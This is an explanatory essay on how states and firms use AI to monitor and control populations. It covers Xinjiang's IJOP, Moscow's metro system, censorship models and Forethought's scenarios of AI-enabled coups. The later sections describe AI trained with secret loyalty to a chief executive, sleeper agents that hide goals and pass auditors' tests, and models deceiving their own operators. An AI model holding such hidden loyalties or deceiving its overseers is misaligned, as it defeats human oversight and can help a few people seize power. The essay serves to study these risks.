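# Institutional AI control of populations: what the concern covers, and how near or speculative it is

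## What institutional AI control means and where the concern came from

In July 2026, during student protests in Delhi over leaked exam papers, police sent vans with 360-degree cameras and facial recognition software to scan the crowds for matches in police databases, the Human Rights Foundation (HRF) reported. According to Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*, police told India's Supreme Court that the software picked out 2,873 people at a single protest site over one week, all with criminal records.

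This is a small instance of institutional AI control, which is the use of AI by an organisation, usually a state or a large company, to monitor, sort, steer or coerce a population. The Delhi vans monitored and sorted people. A government steers people when it uses algorithms to censor social media, and coerces them when it makes arrests after camera matches. Private firms can be part of it too. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes how Flock Safety, an American company, has cameras that read number plates in more than 6,000 US cities, and how police can search the results.

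A use of AI can meet this definition without being wrong. The definition covers police who search a station's cameras for a murder suspect and a city that screens benefit claims for fraud. The concern is that such uses could eventually give the people who run these systems power that courts, elections, rivals and their own staff can no longer check.

### Two neighbouring ideas

Among AI researchers, "AI control" usually means keeping AI systems themselves in check, for instance by monitoring what an AI agent does or limiting the computers it can reach. Institutional AI control means institutions using AI to control people. Progress on the technical problem doesn't solve this political one and might make it worse, because a system that reliably does what its operator wants is more useful to a bad operator. The discussion of concentrated power in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explicitly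 includes cases in which the technology behaves as its operators intend.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) combines the two senses by treating control as something that different parties hold in different amounts. A government can gain control while its people lose it. But the total isn't fixed, and several parties can lose control at once, for example when many companies depend on the same few AI services and those services fail.

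AI takeover is a different scenario, in which AI systems with their own goals take power from everyone, including the people who built them. Institutional control leaves humans in charge, though perhaps very few of them. The two threats share some mechanisms. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that some of the dynamics that could let misaligned AI systems seize power could also let the humans in control of such systems seize it.

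### Power, and when its concentration is extreme

The German sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their will despite resistance. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs adapt this into an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. For example, a mayor tests her power when she builds a park over the objections of the whole street, but not when she builds one that everyone wants. Power concentrates, to varying degrees, when this ability shifts towards fewer people or organisations.

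Stead and Hobbs reserve the word "extreme" for a scenario with three components:

1. AI enables a single actor or a small group to acquire power.
2. That actor uses the power to severely disempower a majority of people.
3. The disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched, meaning that it reinforces itself and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

All three conditions have to hold. A company that corners the market in AI chips may meet only the first. A dictatorship that keeps its citizens powerless with informers and prisons may meet the second and even the third, but AI has enabled none of it. It is somewhat unclear which majority counts. Stead and Hobbs describe the extreme risk as global, and under that description a permanent dictatorship in one country, even a very large one, would not qualify.

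They divide disempowerment into four overlapping kinds. Political disempowerment includes a government using AI surveillance to identify and repress its opponents. Economic disempowerment could happen if AI displaces wages while a few developers capture the value, until governments that depend on those developers have to accept their terms. Coercive disempowerment includes automated enforcement at home and a military lead large enough to neutralise other countries' defences. Epistemic disempowerment concerns what people can know. If most people get their news through AI systems, whoever runs those systems can bury one story and push another.

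### Three claims under one word

Someone who is "concerned" about AI and the control of populations may be claiming any of three quite different things.

- **Documented use.** Organisations already use AI to monitor, sort, steer or coerce people.
- **Entrenchment of a regime.** AI could soon make a particular government so secure that elections, revolts, rivals or the ruler's death no longer end it.
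- **Permanent rule by a few.** AI could leave a handful of people with lasting power over nearly everyone else.

People often fail to distinguish between these, and facial recognition shows why they should. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for peaceful protest. Police found pictures of the scene on a public Telegram channel, worked out who he was and arrested him at a metro station a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about 283 euros. The European Court of Human Rights, in *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), found that police had used facial recognition to identify, locate and arrest him, and had no adequate justification for doing so. By September 2020 Moscow had live facial recognition on all of its roughly 175,000 cameras. Sania and colleagues report that, as of 2022, police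 had detained 141 residents over protests after the metro's face-payment system identified them.

That settles the claim of documented use in Moscow. In Delhi, both accounts accept that police ran facial recognition software at a protest, but they differ on its purpose. Jain (2026), in *Facial Recognition Tool Only Captures Persons Having Criminal Records At Protests*, summarises the police position that the software captured only people with criminal records. Inzamam and Kar (2026), in *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching*, describe a government using surveillance and AI to stamp out dissent. CIVICUS Lens' *Facial recognition the latest weapon against civil society* describes Hungarian legislation that lets the authorities identify and fine anyone at a Pride event. This is weaker evidence than the Delhi accounts because it documents a legal power, not an arrest.

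To show that Moscow's cameras have entrenched the Russian government, someone would have to show that they made it harder to remove than it would otherwise have been. A count of arrests can't show this. It would take evidence that people who would have protested stayed at home, and that their absence changed the government's prospects. The Strasbourg judges held that this use of the technology could have a chilling effect on expression and assembly, but they did not measure the effect. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), noted that ordinary authoritarian government has historically been quite durable, so a regime that buys cameras and survives may have survived without them.

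Permanent rule by a few would take much more than facial recognition, which can find a man carrying a cardboard figure but can't tell a ruler which of his generals has private doubts, choose his successor or hold off a foreign army. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* reasonably argues that concentration of power alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who proposes a path to it has to explain why the available means of correction fail. In Delhi, opponents of the surveillance have asked the High Court and the Supreme Court to declare it unconstitutional and order the data destroyed. The means of correction look much weaker in Moscow, where the Russian government had stopped communicating with the Strasbourg court more than a year before Glukhin won his case there.

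None of this counts against the two larger claims. They may be true, and they may come true in ways that have little to do with cameras, but they need separate evidence.

### "Near-term" and "speculative"

A near-term threat is one that somebody has documented, or that needs only capabilities AI systems have by December 2026. A speculative threat needs capabilities that nobody has shown, or a chain of events with no close precedent. These terms describe the evidence behind a threat, not how likely or harmful it is. A speculative threat can deserve more attention than a near-term one if enough is at stake.

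Where AI control is already documented, the concern is near-term. Sania and colleagues urge policymakers to treat AI-enabled authoritarianism as a current risk, arguing that it does not depend on highly capable models. One of their cases is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system in the Chinese region of Xinjiang. Its cameras use advanced image recognition, but investigators found that fairly simple rules determine who is detained.

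Permanent rule over most of humanity is speculative both because it has no precedent and because most versions of it assume AI systems that could replace whole armies and civil services. Entrenchment of a regime is partly near-term and partly speculative. Existing tools can help a dictator catch protest organisers a week earlier, but no state has yet built systems that would let a dictator do without soldiers or officials. New capabilities can turn a speculative threat into a near-term one within months, though the threat may remain unprecedented for much longer.

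### How the idea developed

Caplan begins his chapter, "The Totalitarian Threat", by noting that the totalitarian states of the twentieth century killed over 100 million civilians, yet the main ones did not last long. He thought their short life was mostly an accident, not inherent to totalitarianism. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their governments were secure even while millions starved. Totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China broke down under later leaders. Khrushchev and Deng eased the terror, and Gorbachev lost control of his reforms. New leaders softened largely because they could see that neighboring countries were richer and freer. A regime could prevent such comparisons by isolating itself, but it would then fall behind its rivals.

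This led Caplan to conclude that better surveillance would help a regime root out dissent but was "unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer", because jailing a few thousand dissidents a year had been enough to keep a whole nation afraid. That conclusion is still hard to reconcile with much of the later debate. He thought the real danger to such a regime was the closet sceptic inside the ruling party, so he worried about technologies that might solve the problem of succession, such as brain scans to expose sceptics, genetic screening for docility, or drugs that keep a dictator alive. Surveillance sounds more dangerous in the same book's chapter on nanotechnology, according to which a state that knew every movement of its people would be more powerful than any repressive regime in history. The two positions are compatible, since Caplan's is about how long a regime lasts and the chapter's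 is about how much power it has.

Caplan saw world government as the political danger, because it would leave people no freer country to compare with their own. He guessed, by his own admission, that there was a 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian world government emerging within 1,000 years and then lasting at least another 1,000. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if it falls to one. He mentioned AI here only in a footnote, in response to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the book's editors, who had suggested that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might let one nation or bloc subjugate the rest. Caplan replied that modern communications made it highly implausible that the first mover could keep its monopoly for long enough. Much of the current debate is about whether that reply still holds.

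Ten years later, Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda written at Oxford, put "robust totalitarianism" first in a list of four catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Dafoe thought it could arise from lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons, and sensors and digital traces everywhere. While Caplan had concentrated on the dictator's heirs, Dafoe added that autonomous weapons could let a ruler repress people without the consent of military personnel, which had historically been one check on leaders. He also thought that democracies could slide into totalitarian rule. But he also raised the possibility of AI advisers that help citizens take part in politics, and of surveillance that uses cryptography to protect privacy. Dafoe warned that focusing on extreme risks did not imply that they were probable.

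Political scientists and human-rights groups started with what governments were already doing. They used the term "digital authoritarianism", which originally meant authoritarian regimes using digital technology to watch, repress and manipulate people at home and abroad. *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* extended the worry to AI and warned of a "postmodern totalitarianism". More recent work focuses on practices rather than types of regime. Sania and colleagues compared six systems, in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, and found features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies. Privacy International's *The 'Authoritarian Use of Technology'* (2026) takes its examples of facial recognition at protests from Brazil, Israel and the Occupied Palestinian Territories, and the United Kingdom. The evidence in this literature is mostly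 about documented use.

The work on power concentration that began in 2025 returned to the larger claims but proposed a different mechanism. The research group Forethought published a report on coups in which AI systems do what plotters once needed human supporters to do, and other researchers described a slower loss of influence that involves no plotters. Articles from 80,000 Hours show the change. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the older article, drew on Caplan and Dafoe, while the newer profile of extreme power concentration is mainly about labour. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Leaders of organisations that size have to convince many people that the work is at least acceptable, but they might not have to if they had an AI workforce.

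80,000 Hours concedes that seizing one institution would not amount to extreme concentration, because no single institution, including the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions today. The profile also lists forces that could limit concentration: more companies could reach the frontier of AI, or AI could make direct democracy easier. By its count, still only a few dozen people in a handful of organisations work in the field.

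### Five views

Some people think AI already serves to control populations, in democracies as well as dictatorships, and that the harm does not depend on further advances in the technology. Others most fear that a few people, perhaps a head of state or the leaders of an AI company, could use advanced systems to seize power outright. A third view is that people lose power gradually, without anyone planning it, as institutions replace them with AI because it is cheaper or better and they lose the leverage that came from being needed. Sceptics answer that AI control is less effective than it looks, because the systems make mistakes and people find ways round them. Defenders of state use argue that governments need these capabilities to catch criminals, prevent attacks and keep up with hostile powers. Some of these views are compatible, so a person can believe that police cameras do real harm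 today and also that they will never keep a dictator in office.

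## The view that AI already serves to control populations

The human-rights researchers and surveillance scholars who hold this view point to places where AI already helps police decide whom to question or detain. They argue that a government can control people with a mediocre algorithm if it also has records about them, a way to join those records together, officers who act on the result, and courts that let them. In their view, most of the harm comes from these ordinary parts of the system.

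Their most common example is Xinjiang, the region in north-western China where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes mass arbitrary detention there since late 2016 and cites credible estimates that the authorities were holding up to a million people in "political education" camps. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) was one of the main surveillance systems in that campaign.

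### How the system in Xinjiang works

In early 2018 Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that police and other officials use to exchange information with the IJOP. Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered the app, revealing what officers had to record and whom they had to investigate. The system collects data, links each person's data to a single identity, scores people and alerts the police, who then act on the alerts.

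Machines collect some of the data. Cameras, some with facial recognition, film people in public, and "wifi sniffers" pick up the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. Checkpoints and the gates of housing estates and schools send the system records of who passes through, and it also monitors electricity use and visits to petrol stations. Officials enter the rest, often during home visits, including a person's blood type, height in centimetres and car colour.

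All this is of limited use to the police until they know which records concern the same person. They link the records by national identity number, so a phone, a car and an electricity account all lead to one file. An officer can find that file from a name, an address or a household's utility account number.

Much of what Human Rights Watch could see of the IJOP seemed to work by simple conditions, such as investigating any driver who is not the car's registered owner. This is cruder than a typical predictive system today, which would give each person a score and flag everyone above a chosen decision threshold. Other triggers in the IJOP included using more electricity than "normal", carrying a phone registered to someone else and leaving one's home area without police permission. The authorities also considered it suspicious to avoid the front door or to have a relative with a new phone number.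 Most of these criteria do not mention religion or ethnicity, and the system appears to collect data on everyone in Xinjiang. However, Sania and colleagues report that the cameras feeding it are connected to several algorithms for detecting Uyghurs.

When someone triggers a rule, the system sends an "investigative mission" to an officer's phone. A mock-up in the app's code gives a man's address, identity number and phone number, and describes him as strongly religious and as having repeatedly appeared in "inappropriate locations". The officer questions the suspect or his relatives, may check his phone for any of 51 suspicious tools, including WhatsApp, and then records whether the suspect needs further investigation. The answers go back into the file, adding data for the next alert.

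The authorities generate lists of people for officials to consider for detention. Some of the others live under house arrest, and some may not enter public places, leave their registered area or leave China. Checkpoints enforce these limits. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) describes how Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington, scanned her identity card at a shopping mall in the summer of 2019 and looked into the camera. An alarm went off and guards pulled her aside. She had forgotten her usual trick of claiming that she had left her card at home and acting like a rich student from the Han majority who couldn't be bothered with mall security.

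The IJOP depends on people throughout. Since 2014, Xinjiang has sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch residents, and one of them complained that colleagues' eyes were red from entering data into the system. The IJOP's app also scores officials on how well they complete their tasks. According to *The party's AI*, a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), early versions of the IJOP wrongly classified some people as high risk, but police had orders to follow it without question.

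This raises the question of how much the AI adds. China had informers, secret files and tight residence controls under Mao, and a state that can spare 200,000 officials could repress people without any software. Human Rights Watch has a good answer. Mao-era police could detain anyone found outside their registered area, which kept people under control but would cripple an economy that needs workers to move around. The IJOP lets the authorities restrict the people they distrust while most others travel to work. On this account, the software mainly lets a government repress people without giving up as much economic growth.

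The details come from a November 2017 version of the app. Human Rights Watch never logged in or reached the central servers, so it could not tell to what extent the central system used more advanced methods. More recently, *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi 2026) used procurement records to map the surveillance supply chains of Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, and found the same architecture in all four. The study draws on more than 300,000 government and company records, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng 2026). Such records are good evidence of what the state chose to buy, but much weaker evidence of how officers use it.

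### Six systems in six countries

Four of the six systems that Sania and colleagues compared come from countries that democracy indexes class as democracies, which bears on the objection that Xinjiang shows only what a brutal government does with any tool. They traced each system through ten stages: the original idea, public justification, procurement, design, integration with other systems, testing, rollout, oversight, safeguards and current state. They used public material, including procurement notices, technical audits, court and tribunal testimony, leaked screenshots and investigative journalism, and examined most of it in July and August 2025.

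| System | Where | Purpose | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reads number plates for police, businesses and residents' associations | Officers log vague reasons for searches, which makes audits ineffective |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Scan faces in public to find suspects | Operators have wide discretion over what counts as proportionate use |
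| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam, Netherlands | Looked for fraud in welfare applications | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
| Lavender | Israel, for use in Gaza | Recommended people as military targets | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking each target |
| IJOP | Xinjiang, China | Flags residents for investigation | Simple rules determine detentions |
| Sfera | Moscow, Russia | Takes metro fares by face scan | Past protesters report arrests ahead of big holidays |

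Sania and colleagues found that the same features enable authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected the features to differ sharply. Governments merged databases and used ordinary administrative records for policing. Laws left gaps. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data, for example, exempts law enforcement and intelligence work from its restrictions. Where safeguards existed, staff ignored them. The Israeli military stated that its analysts verified every target against legal criteria, but investigative reports describe analysts who checked only that the target was male.

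Spreading a system among many owners did not make it safer. Few people can veto a use of a central database such as the IJOP or Sfera. Flock's customers own the data their cameras collect, but many of them are private citizens or businesses with no legal training. Informal sharing between customers and the police has given federal agencies a way around state laws. When someone misuses the network, it is unclear whether the company, the police or the camera's owner is responsible, and the company can't detect the misuse itself.

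A system also didn't need to be accurate to be used. The military used Lavender even though it had an error margin of 10 per cent in identifying people. Sania and colleagues argue that the IJOP's mix of advanced cameras and arbitrary rules made mass detention possible. A more precise system would presumably have flagged fewer people. Errors may be a reason to doubt that AI control achieves its aims, but that does little to help the people it flags by mistake.

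These findings have limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Six cases can't show how common such systems are, especially since the researchers chose them partly because enough information about them was public in English. The cases also differ greatly in scale and purpose. Lavender is an awkward example of AI in a democracy, since the people it targeted had no vote in Israel. Most importantly, the researchers looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left features that restrain such practices for later work. The study therefore shows that democracies have some of the same enabling features, but not that they run the same risk.

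The outcomes of the six systems suggest that the restraints matter. Amsterdam is the only government confirmed to have scrapped its system, SlimmeCheck. It had run a pilot, let outsiders evaluate it and disclosed the results, and officials could point to data showing that SlimmeCheck did worse than the old method. Lavender may no longer be in use, partly because of international pressure. The other four systems are expanding, two of them in democracies.

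Ryan and colleagues put more weight on the type of regime. They accept that predictive policing and automated welfare checks have done harm in democracies, but see this mostly as a by-product of weak oversight and commercial incentives, whereas in China "it's engineered by design". Intent clearly helps predict what a government will do next, but it matters less to someone whose benefits stop because of a bad model. A later government with worse intentions would also inherit the same databases.

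Barez, Friend and colleagues, in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025), try to say what it is about the technology that makes it politically useful. They name four features:

1. It takes in data on whole populations.
2. It reaches conclusions by "black-box" methods that outsiders can't inspect.
3. It automates predictions about what people will do.
4. It works in real time.

Each of these can defeat a particular check on power. In Britain, for instance, the bodies that oversee bulk interception of communications cannot inspect the raw data. Secret risk scores, such as those American officials gave to air travellers, can hide discrimination for years. When police use live facial recognition at a protest, a court may not review the decision until months later. Barez and colleagues claim only that machine learning can make authoritarian politics more effective. They take no position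 on whether it is a main cause of the worldwide turn towards such politics.

Their list only partly fits the IJOP. The same paper's abstract lists "no human in the loop" instead of speed, but the IJOP involves humans at almost every step. Its known rules are also simple. They were opaque to the people of Xinjiang because the police kept them secret, and research into more explainable AI would not have changed that.

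### What language models have added

The systems above mostly match a face or number plate against a list, or a person's behaviour against a rule. Language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can read, summarise and write, so they can take over work that used to need a literate, politically alert employee. Most published evidence on how governments use them for control is about China. Ryan and colleagues, funded by the Human Rights Foundation, drew on procurement documents, company filings, job advertisements and their own tests of Chinese models.

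The biggest reported change is in censorship. Chinese law makes online platforms responsible for policing what their users post, which creates a market for cheap ways to comply. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built AI systems that screen text, images, audio and video, and they sell these to smaller firms. AI now does much of the screening and deletes banned material within seconds. The models are also censored. Under a 2025 national standard, developers must test them on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk.

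Companies still hire human censors. In a sample of 100 job advertisements from 2025, employers asked for qualities such as "political acumen" and most often offered between 3,000 and 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840). People are better than the software at catching satire, coded jokes and sudden changes in what the Party considers sensitive. They also report the software's mistakes so that engineers can correct them, which Ryan and colleagues expect will reduce the need for human reviewers.

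Commercial models, including DeepSeek's, handle Uyghur and Tibetan poorly because there is little money in serving such small groups, so millions of people can post things that automated filters can't read. The Chinese state is paying to close this gap. A national laboratory that the education ministry set up in Beijing in 2023 develops models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean, and aims to build a "prevention and control platform" for public opinion. A law on ethnic unity that took effect in mid-2026 may have increased the need for such a platform. It forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) argues that only AI could supply the labour to enforce a law so broad. This is a reasonable inference, but it has not yet been documented.

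The evidence from police stations and courts is thinner, and much of it comes from agencies praising their own projects. Many local police bureaus announced in 2025 that they had adopted DeepSeek's models. One county in Gansu described a platform that analyses suspects' movements and the features of their vehicles. Ryan and colleagues think that such uses are at an early stage. In Shanghai, prosecutors use a model that recommends whether to charge a suspect. They can still drop a case against the model's advice, but they must explain why and send an approval form to a superior. Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI increases the existing dangers of Chinese justice but does not create a new type of danger.

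OpenAI's reports on accounts it has banned provide direct but limited evidence, since the company sees only what people type into its products. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user, probably connected to a government body, who wanted help with a proposal for a system to compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. Another user asked for promotional material for a tool to scan X, Facebook, YouTube and other sites for political, ethnic and religious content. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone built or used either tool. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) mentions later requests for help designing social media monitoring systems.

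OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives the fullest account. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics at home and abroad. The user claimed that 300 operators worked on them in one province, with equivalent teams elsewhere, and referred to more than 100 tactics. Operators flooded conversations with irrelevant posts and filed false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended. They spread a fake obituary of the activist Jie Lijian, with photographs of a gravestone. Some tactics were offline, such as false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord.

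ChatGPT refused when this user asked it to plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. About two weeks later, the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The reports mention experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen, open-weight models that anyone with the hardware can download and run. A refusal by one company's model therefore seems to have hindered the operators very little.

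The campaign mostly failed. OpenAI's investigators found YouTube videos with no more than four views. By the user's own figures, one unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 got more than 300 shares or comments. AI makes posts easier to write but doesn't ensure that people read them. The harassment of individuals may have worked better, since the user reported that some dissidents had posted less or given up. OpenAI could match some of the user's claims to activity online, including the obituary, but not all of them. A police officer writing to superiors also has reasons to exaggerate.

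Freedom House, an American organisation, scores countries on internet freedom. Its report *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) found that internet freedom fell worldwide for the sixteenth year running, with declines in 16 of the 38 countries covered and gains in 8. The steepest fall was in Iran, where the authorities killed thousands of protesters, imprisoned around 50,000 people and later cut most of the population off from the internet for about 88 days, none of which required a language model. The clearest role for AI in Freedom House's findings is in propaganda. Of its 21 indicators, the score for manipulation of online information has fallen most consistently over 15 years, and Freedom House lists AI-generated content among the common methods, along with paid commenters and fake news sites. Much of that decline came before language models were widely available.

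### Whether talk of takeovers distracts from present harm

Many of these researchers think the debate about AI risk focuses on the wrong dangers. Sania and colleagues contrast the current risk they describe with risks that depend on frontier models, for which they cite Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, among other works. The Strategist's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, published by ASPI, objects that the usual definition of AI safety leaves out abuse by governments, which is already happening. The objection has some merit, because if a "safe" model is one that won't deceive its developers or help make a weapon, a model that reliably sorts Tibetan posts for the police could pass every test.

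It is harder to show that one concern has taken attention from the other. Barez and colleagues searched the papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences for keywords that suggest work useful for resisting authoritarian AI, and concluded that the field gives such work limited attention. But neglect has many causes, and keyword counts don't show whether researchers would have worked on privacy if they had never heard of AI takeovers. Only a few dozen people work on extreme power concentration, too few to crowd out much other work. The complaint is more plausible against AI safety as a whole, a larger field that mostly studies what AI systems might do of their own accord.

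The camps also overlap. Sania and colleagues did their research with support from an Oxford programme funded by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and they thank a co-author of the coup report for feedback.

Those who worry about both dangers can reply that they have the same causes. Barez and colleagues suggest that surveillance that anticipates dissent could lead to the "gradual disempowerment" of citizens, as a state trying to maximise its power comes to disregard what they want. Some of the documented systems support the connection more directly. The IJOP grades the officials who use it, and under the Shanghai model prosecutors must justify leniency. Both systems put pressure on the state's own staff, whose reluctance has long limited what rulers can do, so this limit can weaken even if machines don't replace the staff.

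The remedies also partly overlap. Barez and colleagues call for better methods of explaining a model's decisions and for records of its use that outsiders can verify. Sania and colleagues recommend limits on sharing data between agencies, and performance standards that a system must meet before a pilot begins. Tamper-proof records would help expose a police force that searches for protesters, and could also expose a small group secretly using a company's AI for its own ends.

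But some remedies serve only one of the two purposes. Strict limits on biometric databases would have protected the Moscow protesters but would do little about a handful of executives with sole access to a powerful model. Restrictions on who may control the most capable systems wouldn't have affected the IJOP, which ran on rules simple enough for a clerk to apply. Barez and colleagues admit that even the privacy techniques they favour have this problem, because encryption can't stop a government from ordering people to install a camera.

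## The view that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power

The police platform in Xinjiang depends on officials to enter data and officers to act on its alerts, so the rulers who use it need their support. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider what could happen if rulers no longer needed such officials and officers. They conclude that a small group, or even one person, could take over a state, including an established democracy.

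They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of organisations that build the most advanced AI. They have in mind AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as strategic planning, weapons development and hacking, and can control robots that fully replace soldiers. No such system existed when they wrote, and they say that all the main risks they describe depend on AI much more advanced than that of April 2025.

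### Why a coup needs many people today

In a military coup, part of the army takes power by force or the threat of it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's argument that such coups depend on what soldiers expect of each other. Soldiers don't want to fight their own countrymen, so each tries to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that they have already won. Sometimes they gather the senior commanders and tell them that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup, which becomes more or less true if nobody objects.

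Very small forces can topple governments. 80,000 Hours gives the examples of the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and the ten soldiers who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. But the ten soldiers in Ghana needed thousands of others to stand aside. In a mature democracy, soldiers are mostly loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, so people would probably not believe a general who announced that he had taken over. Plotters also need people's cooperation after they win. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back.

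In an executive coup, a head of state removes the checks on their power, for instance by packing the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which had been a democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. An executive coup takes longer than seizing power by force, and it requires a coalition of officials who will carry out the leader's orders and supporters who have a cause they can believe in. Needing their cooperation limits how brazen the leader can be.

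Forethought argues that advanced AI could do the work of these people during and after a seizure of power. The report identifies three risk factors: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

### Singular loyalty and the head of state

Singular loyalty means openly building AI systems to obey one leader, regardless of the law or the institution's rules. Making AI loyal in this way takes no breakthrough, since developers already try to make it follow instructions. It is harder to make AI capable enough to replace soldiers by controlling drones and robots, or to run enough of a ministry to replace its staff. How soon it could do either is disputed.

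Davidson told AXRP that a coup could succeed if 10 per cent of military systems were loyal to the plotter and the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Military robots built to stay out of politics, which engineers might think prudent, would therefore not stop a coup.

Davidson describes how this could happen in the United States. In his scenario, the government rushes to deploy autonomous weapons during a period of tension with China. The president says they should obey the commander-in-chief, as drones always have. Critics point out that he could use them to stage a coup, but he has enough supporters to get his way. He then ignores one check on his power after another, without needing to announce a coup, and when people protest he orders the machines to clear the streets. Davidson isn't confident that current law would forbid such an arrangement, but he thinks it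 would go against the clear intention of the Constitution, whose framers did not plan for a robot army.

Forethought gives several reasons why the military might accept weapons like these. Specifying when a machine should refuse an order is difficult, and commanders may not trust it to decide. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for staying within the law. A war scare could also cut testing short.

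The political step is the least convincing, because the president acts openly while people still staff the courts, the legislature and the officer corps. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the president continues despite media protests and officials' resignations, and the judges let him. A leader who can do that has already beaten most of his opponents, so it is somewhat unclear how much of his success is due to AI. But if a president acts openly and claims a legal right to do so, his opponents have no secret plan to expose.

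### Secret loyalty and the AI company

The head of a company can't openly ask for an army that obeys him. He would need secret loyalty, a hidden disposition that someone trains into an AI system so that it serves a particular person or group. Forethought describes a sequence like this:

1. A chief executive replaces his engineers with AI systems that do what he tells them.
2. He orders these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and no other human knows.
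3. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the one it designs.
4. The military tests and buys systems that these AIs helped to develop.
5. He gives the order, and they seize power for him.

Davidson could think of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to stage a coup. He suggests this is because the state trains the soldiers who use the weapons, and because it buys from several companies, which would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would not need those soldiers, and if one company's AI designed all of them, that company would not need to conspire with others.

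For the plan to work, AI would have to do nearly all AI research. It would also have to keep a hidden goal through later training, pass tests that experts designed to expose it, and recognise the right moment to act. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. But 80,000 Hours notes that the hidden objectives shown so far are very basic and easy to detect.

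The fourth step looks the hardest. Davidson told AXRP that a company's general-purpose model probably wouldn't fly the drones itself. The military would use hundreds of specialised systems that interact in complicated ways, and the plotter's AI would have to help build them so that he could control them all. Contractors would review the designs, and the military already looks for Chinese attempts at sabotage. Davidson thinks that gaining this control "might just turn out not to be doable". The plotter could also be caught years later if someone invented a better test and ran it on an old copy of the model.

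Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, suggested another obstacle. An executive who knows that his AI can deceive every auditor should wonder whether it is deceiving him too. If he guessed wrong, he would give up a comfortable life to hand power to a machine. Davidson replied that the company might keep its best tests to itself, since an AI that has learned to pass an outsider's test can't necessarily pass one it has never seen. This is a fair reply, but it only helps a company that is much better at testing AI than anyone else. Davidson conceded that fear of misaligned AI might hold back a plotter, who would want to get his AI into the military faster than his competitors.

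### Exclusive access

Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. It could be dangerous even if the government and the army hadn't automated anything. The AI would have to be much better than human experts at hacking, strategy or designing weapons, and the plotters' opponents would have to lack anything comparable. If everyone had such systems, people could use them to keep each other in check.

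Forethought argues that the leading AI company could pull far ahead of its rivals once AI automates AI research. The report cites Davidson's estimate of a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after full automation, better software alone would improve AI's capabilities as much as three years of overall progress at recent rates. If that happened, a company four months ahead would initially have a huge lead, though people disagree about how long it could keep it. AI would also replace the company's researchers, who now need access to the best models, so perhaps only a few executives would still have access.

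A small group with exclusive access to advanced AI could use it to hack into weapons the state had already deployed. The group could also build its own weapons in automated factories, which Davidson, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, called "self-built hard power". But he considers exclusive access alone a much less certain route to a coup than a loyal robot army. He thinks the obvious use of a brilliant AI adviser would be to ask it how to get loyal systems into the military. A secret factory that could defeat an army would require more from superintelligence, and Davidson calls such claims "sci-fi-esque".

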